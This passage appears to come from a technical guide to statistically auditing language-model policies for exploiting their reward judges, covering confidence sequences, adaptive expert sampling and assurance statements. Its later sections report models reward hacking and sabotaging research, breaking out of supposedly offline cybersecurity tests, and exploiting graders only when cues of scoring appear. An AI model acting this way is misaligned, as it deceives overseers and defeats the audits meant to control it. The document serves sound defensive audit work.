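| 95% confidence at each checkpoint, no correction | 299 | 5,980 |
| Error split equally | 597 | 11,940 |
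| Most of the error assigned to the last checkpoint | 148 for each of the first 19, 321 for the last | 3,133 |

If the number of audits isn't known in advance, the auditor can allow audit k an error probability of 5% / (k(k + 1)). These probabilities are 2.5%, 0.83%, 0.42% and so on, and their sum never exceeds 5%. For a 1% bound, the first audit needs 368 clean reviews and the twentieth needs 900.

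A developer who makes only one claim needs none of this. If a held-out judge picks the checkpoint and experts then review a fresh sample from it, the usual 299 clean reviews are enough, because the experts' results did not influence the choice.

### Stopping a review when the evidence is sufficient

Testing the same checkpoint repeatedly causes a similar problem. The fixed plans for a 5% bound range from 59 reviews with no failures to 181 reviews with at most four. Used alone, each plan wrongly passes a policy with a prevalence of 5% at most 5% of the time. But an auditor who starts with the first plan and moves to the next whenever the policy doesn't pass would pass that policy about 12% of the time. With no limit on the number of reviews, the policy would eventually pass.

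A confidence sequence allows the auditor to look after every review. An ordinary upper bound Uₙ holds with 95% confidence at one sample size n, chosen in advance. A confidence sequence meets a stronger condition:

P(true value ≤ Uₙ for every n) ≥ 95%

Statisticians call such a bound anytime-valid, because it remains valid whenever the auditor decides to stop.

The betting method of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas already has this property, because its 5% limit applies to the chance that the gambler ever reaches $20, however many reviews there are. The auditor can therefore stop as soon as the gambler reaches $20.

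To test a prevalence of 5% with a bet of λ = 0.5, each clean response multiplies the gambler's money by 1.025 and each failure multiplies it by 0.525. The auditor can stop after the following numbers of reviews:

| Failures found | Reviews needed under a plan fixed in advance | Reviews needed with betting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 122 |
| 1 | 93 | 149 |
| 2 | 124 | 176 |
| 4 | 181 | 230 |

The auditor has to choose one row of the second column before starting, but can use every row of the third column in the same audit. If the true prevalence is 1%, the betting audit eventually succeeds, after about 170 reviews on average, while the fixed plan with 181 reviews fails about 4% of the time.

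A larger bet reaches the target sooner when every response is clean. With λ = 1, 62 clean reviews are enough, but the gambler loses 95% of their money on a single failure.

The gambler also has to restart with $1 at each checkpoint. Otherwise, 62 clean reviews of an early checkpoint could seem to establish a 5% bound for a later one whose responses nobody had read. A confidence sequence corrects for repeated looks at one policy, but an auditor who makes claims about several checkpoints still has to divide the allowed error probability among them.

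### Choosing the next case from earlier reviews

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, combine a confidence sequence with automated scores and a sampling rule that improves as labels come in. To apply their method to a frozen checkpoint, the auditor would put its responses in random order and process them one at a time:

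1. Several cheap judges score the response.
2. A statistical model, trained on the expert labels so far, predicts the severity an expert would find and how uncertain that prediction is.
3. The response receives a chance of review in proportion to the uncertainty, with a minimum so that every response could be chosen. The auditor sets the scale so that the average chance matches the budget.
4. A random draw decides whether the expert reads the response.

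Until the expert has labelled at least 30 responses, every response has the same chance of review.

Suppose the standard deviation of severity is 0.25 among the 10% of responses that the judges flag as suspicious and 0.05 among the rest. With a budget of one review for every five responses, the suspicious ones have a 71% chance of review and the others a 14% chance. Of 1,000 responses, the expert would read about 71 suspicious ones and 129 others. The earlier example with high-reward responses had the same split, but here the method learns it during the audit.

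Each response then contributes

f + (R / π) × (s − f)

to the estimate of mean severity, where f is the predicted severity, s is the expert's, π is the chance of review, and R is 1 if the expert read the response and 0 if not. An unread response contributes only its prediction. If the expert finds a severity of 0.3 in a response with a prediction of 0.02 and a 14% chance of review, the correction counts about seven times, because that response stands for seven similar ones. On average the correction removes any error in the prediction, as in the difference estimator. The method then bets on a combination of these terms that it also learns from earlier responses.

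Gao and colleagues tested the method on three datasets with existing human labels. To get an interval 10 percentage points wide, it needed fewer labels than the best competing method:

| Quantity estimated | Labels needed | Best competitor | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Chatbot Arena comparisons where a judge agreed with the user | about 870 | about 1,100 | 21% |
| Average political leaning of news articles | 483 | 566 | 15% |
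| Share of headlines containing misinformation | 616 | 742 | 17% |

The true values were 62%, 52% and 55%, so the results may not carry over to a mean severity of 2%. The saving could be larger, because the sampling rule helps most when uncertainty varies a lot between responses. In the example with standard deviations of 0.25 and 0.05, the rule would reduce the variance by about 42% compared with reviewing at random.

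In simulations, sending experts the cases on which the judges were undecided worked about as well as choosing cases at random, and sending them the cases on which the judges disagreed worked markedly worse. Judges can agree on an answer whose severity is still uncertain, so disagreement can miss uncertain cases. The learned rule used 10.4% fewer labels than random choice to reach a width of 6 points.

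Gao and colleagues ran three further simulations with bad judges. In the first, all the judges were biased upwards, enough to turn a score of 50% into 82%. In the second, they raised the correlation between the judges' errors from about 0.16 to 0.82. In the third, all the judges misread an important hidden feature in the same 8% of cases. The intervals kept at least 95% coverage in all three, and the method still needed the fewest labels. As with the difference estimator, poor judges reduce precision without reducing the intervals' coverage.

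These guarantees assume that the human labels contain no errors and that the population does not change, so one audit cannot span several checkpoints. Allowing the auditor to stop at any time also widens the interval. With about 2,000 labels in the main simulation, the anytime-valid interval was 5.4 points wide, compared with 3.4 for an interval calculated once at the end. Matching the narrower width would take roughly 2.5 times as many labels, so an auditor who knows how many reviews the budget allows should usually fix the number in advance.

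### What can change between audits

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, one exploit tripled its share of high-scoring responses in 18 steps. Suppose an exploit appears in 0.1% of responses at the time of an audit and its frequency doubles every 10 steps. A sample of 299 responses has a 74% chance of missing it. If the sample misses it, the audit's published upper bound is 1%, but 50 steps later the exploit appears in 3.2% of responses.

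Other behaviour can change just as suddenly. thezvi's *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* quotes Anthropic's account of an experiment in which a model was given hints about how to exploit real coding environments. When the model learned to exploit them, it also began to cooperate with bad actors and sabotage research. An audit shortly before then would not have found these behaviours.

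An auditor could in theory extend a bound to later training steps by limiting how far the policy has moved, but the limit is too strict to be practical, so auditors need some other way to decide when to repeat the audit. The prevalence of any behaviour can differ between the audited policy and a later one by at most √(KL / 2), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their distributions over whole responses, a standard measure of how much they differ. Keeping the difference below 1 percentage point this way requires a KL below 0.0002. A KL of only 0.001 per token adds up to 0.5 over a 500-token response, which allows a difference of up to 50 percentage points.

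### A cheap signal from the policy's own probabilities

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. The policy never sees the rubric during training, but researchers can put it in the instructions during a test. The policy then writes ten responses to each of 300 prompts with the rubric in view. For each response, the researchers calculate how probable the policy finds the text with the rubric and without it. The self-internalization gap is

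gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with the rubric)

The gap is normally negative, because the policy could see the rubric when it wrote the responses. If the average log-probability per token is −1.1 without the rubric and −0.7 with it, the gap is −0.4, and a typical token is about 67% as likely without the rubric. A gap near zero means the policy already tends to write what it would write if it could see the rubric.

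Within each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the reference panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97. Two quantities that both rise through most of a run often correlate strongly, so the timing of their peaks is more informative. In every run, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. With the weak judges, the gap peaked partway through training and then levelled off or fell, while the training judge's reward kept rising until, or nearly until, the end.

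Stopping at the gap's peak instead of the training judge's peak would have brought a modest practical gain. Across three model sizes trained with the weak medical judge, panel reward at the gap's peak was at most 0.13% below that of the best checkpoint, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below at the training judge's peak.

Mahmoud and colleagues tested two other explanations for the pattern and found evidence against both. The first was that the gap closed because responses written with the rubric got worse, but in the weak-judge runs the panel scores of these responses stayed high and steady, averaging 0.81 in medicine and 0.67 in science. The second was that the gap closed because responses got longer, but medical responses grew more with the weak judge (4.1-fold), whose gap stalled, than with the strong judge (2.8-fold), whose gap kept closing.

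The gap can't replace an upper bound, because it measures a difference in probability per token and nothing converts that into severity. It also shows when the policy stops improving, which can be long after exploitation begins. In the medical run with the weak judge, the gap peaked at step 250, but the panel had already rejected 39% of the new credits, by weight, in the first 25-step window. Nor can the gap reveal what the rubric omits. With the strong medical judge, it improved until the end of training, even though panel models without the rubric preferred the original model on most prompts. The evidence comes from one training run per setting, and the panel's reward is also a score from model judges.

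The gap is still useful for deciding when to order an expert review. A developer could compute it every 25 steps and order a review whenever it has gone 50 steps without a new high. Regular audits would continue, because exploitation can grow while the gap is still closing. Since nobody knows in advance how many reviews this will trigger, the auditor can use the rule that gives each later audit a smaller share of the error.

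### One complete assurance statement

Suppose a developer trains a medical policy for 600 steps and plans audits at steps 200, 400 and 600. The statement for the last audit might read:

> The audit covered checkpoint 600 of run M7, with the standard system prompt and a sampling temperature of 1.0. The population was the 20,000 medical questions that users asked in June, with one response to each. The developer did not use these questions to train the policy, revise the judge or rubrics, or choose the checkpoint. Severity is the share of the reward from judge version 3, under rubric version 5, that physicians consider unearned, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). After the developer had frozen the policy, judge and rubrics, the auditor drew 600 responses by simple random sampling. Two physicians from a pool of twelve marked each of the 600 without seeing the judge's score or each other's marks, and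 a third settled disagreements about whether severity exceeded 0.5. Two responses had a severity above 0.5. The physicians also caught 57 of 60 planted faults above that threshold. The auditor concluded that fewer than 1.5% of the 20,000 responses have a severity above 0.5, under a plan that gives 95% confidence across all three audits. This bound assumes that physicians catch real faults of this severity at least as often as planted ones.

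The bound accounts for uncertainty in both the random sample and the physicians' sensitivity. The plan allows a 1% chance of error for each of the first two audits and 3% for the last, of which 2% covers the sample and 1% covers sensitivity. Two failures in 600 reviews give an upper bound of 1.25% at 98% confidence. Catching 57 of 60 planted faults gives a lower limit on sensitivity of 84% at 99% confidence. Dividing 1.25% by 0.84 gives a combined bound of just under 1.5%.

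If physicians were half as likely to catch real faults, the bound would be 3.0%. The audit takes about 330 hours of physicians' time, at 15 minutes per response for two physicians, not counting any third opinions. The bound covers errors by the judge but not gaps in the rubric, which would need a second statement based on ratings of overall quality.

### When users ask different questions

The statement covers the questions users asked in June. Suppose 10% of them were about drug interactions, where 6% of responses exceed the threshold, compared with 0.3% for other questions. Overall prevalence is then 0.9%, well within the bound. If a pharmacy chain adopts the model and drug interactions become 40% of all questions, prevalence rises to 2.6% even though the policy hasn't changed.

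An auditor who knows the new mix can reweight the results by topic, but each topic then needs enough reviews of its own. A sample of 600 would contain only about 60 questions on drug interactions. Even if all 60 responses were clean, the 95% upper bound for that topic would be 4.9%.

Reweighting can't help with questions unlike any in the audit. If a share w of future questions is entirely new and the rest resemble the audited ones, the bound becomes

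(1 − w) × 1.5% + w

because every response to a new kind of question could be severely over-credited. With only 5% new questions, the bound is 6.4%.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a well-known example of this problem. A game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right. Auditing any number of levels with the coin in the same place would not have shown whether the agent was seeking the coin or just running to the right.

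Anthropic had a more serious version of this problem in 2026, when Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet access. Its pre-release audits had not found misalignment this severe. According to Anthropic, those audits had never included a cybersecurity exercise that showed mixed signs of being simulated and real and could not be solved within the permitted scope. When researchers later built such a test, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. These incidents show how common a behaviour can be in situations that an audit leaves out, although they did not involve exploiting a judge.

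Even a list of past transcripts can be incomplete. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts in which Claude had internet access, and that set contained a fourth incident. A random sample of any size from the original list would have missed it too. An auditor should therefore check that the list is complete before sampling from it.

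### When the policy responds to signs of grading

A policy may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a grader. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic describes training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on a large and varied set of real exploits. The model seemed to choose whatever it believed would earn a high reward in the current episode, even if that was harmful, deceptive or clearly against the user's wishes. But it appeared aligned when nothing in the context suggested a reward or grader, and when the highest-scoring action was also the one an aligned model would take.

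The Opus model showed no signs of broader misalignment, unlike the model in the earlier experiment that thezvi describes. A wide-ranging behavioural audit would have had a good chance of detecting the earlier model, but it could miss the Opus model's exploitation if few of the audit's scenarios included a visible grader. Asking the Opus model about its behaviour might not have helped either, because it did not seem aware of its tendency to exploit rewards.

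Audits are better at detecting behaviour that appears everywhere. "Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur", published on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* in January 2026, tested the company's pre-release auditing methods on models trained to sabotage it overtly. Detecting these models does not show that the same methods would detect a model that misbehaves only when it expects to be scored.

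Suppose a policy severely exploits the judge in 20% of responses when the prompt mentions a score or checklist, and in 0.2% otherwise. If 0.5% of the audited prompts contain such a cue, the policy severely exploits the judge in about 0.3% of responses across the audit population. A company that deploys the model with a checklist in every prompt would see severe exploitation in 20% of responses.

An auditor can look for this by running each prompt twice, once with a grading cue and once without, and having experts mark both responses without knowing which is which. Suppose that in 15 of 200 pairs, only the response with the cue is severely over-credited, and in one pair, only the response without it is. If the cue had no effect, a split at least this uneven toward the cued responses would occur about 0.03% of the time. The test covers only the cues the auditor thinks of, and a policy may respond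 to subtler ones.

Conversely, a policy may behave better because it recognizes an audit. Using real users' questions, with their original wording and system prompt, makes an audit harder to recognize. A model may also fail to take simulated tests seriously. In Anthropic's replication of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the results imply for real systems.

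Auditors can also test their methods on a model with a known fault. In an earlier study of alignment audits, Anthropic taught a model about exploitable errors in reward models and then trained it to exploit them, giving auditors a hidden objective to find. A developer could similarly train a model to exploit a grader only when the grader is visible. If the audit fails to find the exploitation in that model, a clean result for the real policy is weak evidence that the policy doesn't exploit its grader.

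### When audit results return to training

If a checkpoint fails its audit, the developer will probably retrain the policy and try again. Each new audit needs a fresh sample and its own share of the total allowed error probability. Otherwise, a developer whose policies all have a prevalence just over 1% could keep submitting them until one produced 299 clean reviews by luck, which would take about 20 attempts on average.

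Fresh samples don't prevent a second problem, which is that retraining removes mainly the faults that experts can see. Suppose 3% of responses have plain faults, which experts catch 90% of the time, and 1% have polished faults, which experts catch 10% of the time. The developer trains on the audit's findings until plain faults fall to 0.1%:

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
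| True prevalence | 4.0% | 1.1% |
| Experts' sensitivity | 70% | 17% |
| Rate the experts report | 2.8% | 0.19% |
| Prevalence corrected with the original sensitivity | 4.0% | 0.27% |

The policy has improved, but the corrected figure is four times too low. The auditor would need new planted cases that include polished faults.

The auditor can reduce the problem by reporting only pass or fail, so that the developer can't train on individual responses. But the developer can still learn from repeated verdicts which training recipes tend to pass.

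### When a low average hides severe cases

A mean severity below 1% still allows almost 1% of responses to be entirely over-credited, which could be nearly 10,000 answers a month on a service that answers a million questions in that time. The statement's prevalence bound is more informative, but it still allows almost 300 of the 20,000 responses to have a severity above 0.5.

Severity measures unearned reward, not harm. If an answer to the warfarin question recommends a dangerous dose of ibuprofen but earns most of its reward legitimately, its severity might be only 0.2, and it would not count as a failure under the statement. A developer worried about injuries should define them as a separate kind of failure and bound their rate directly.

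Random sampling is poorly suited to very rare harms. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 responses could cause serious injury, experts would need to review 29,956 responses and find none that could. At 15 minutes each, the reviews would take about 7,500 hours.

Some harms can occur only in an identifiable subset of responses, so bounding their rate takes far fewer expert reviews. For example, a dangerous dose can appear only in a response that states a dose. Suppose a text search finds doses in 2% of responses. If experts review a random 299 of these and find no dangerous doses, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1% in that subset, and therefore below 0.02% among all responses. A simple random sample of all responses would need 14,978 clean reviews to establish the same bound. This calculation assumes that the search finds every dose, including those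 written in words or given as a number of tablets. The auditor can test this by having people read a random sample of the responses the search didn't flag, but that sample can show only that missed doses are uncommon, so the bound must allow for any that remain.
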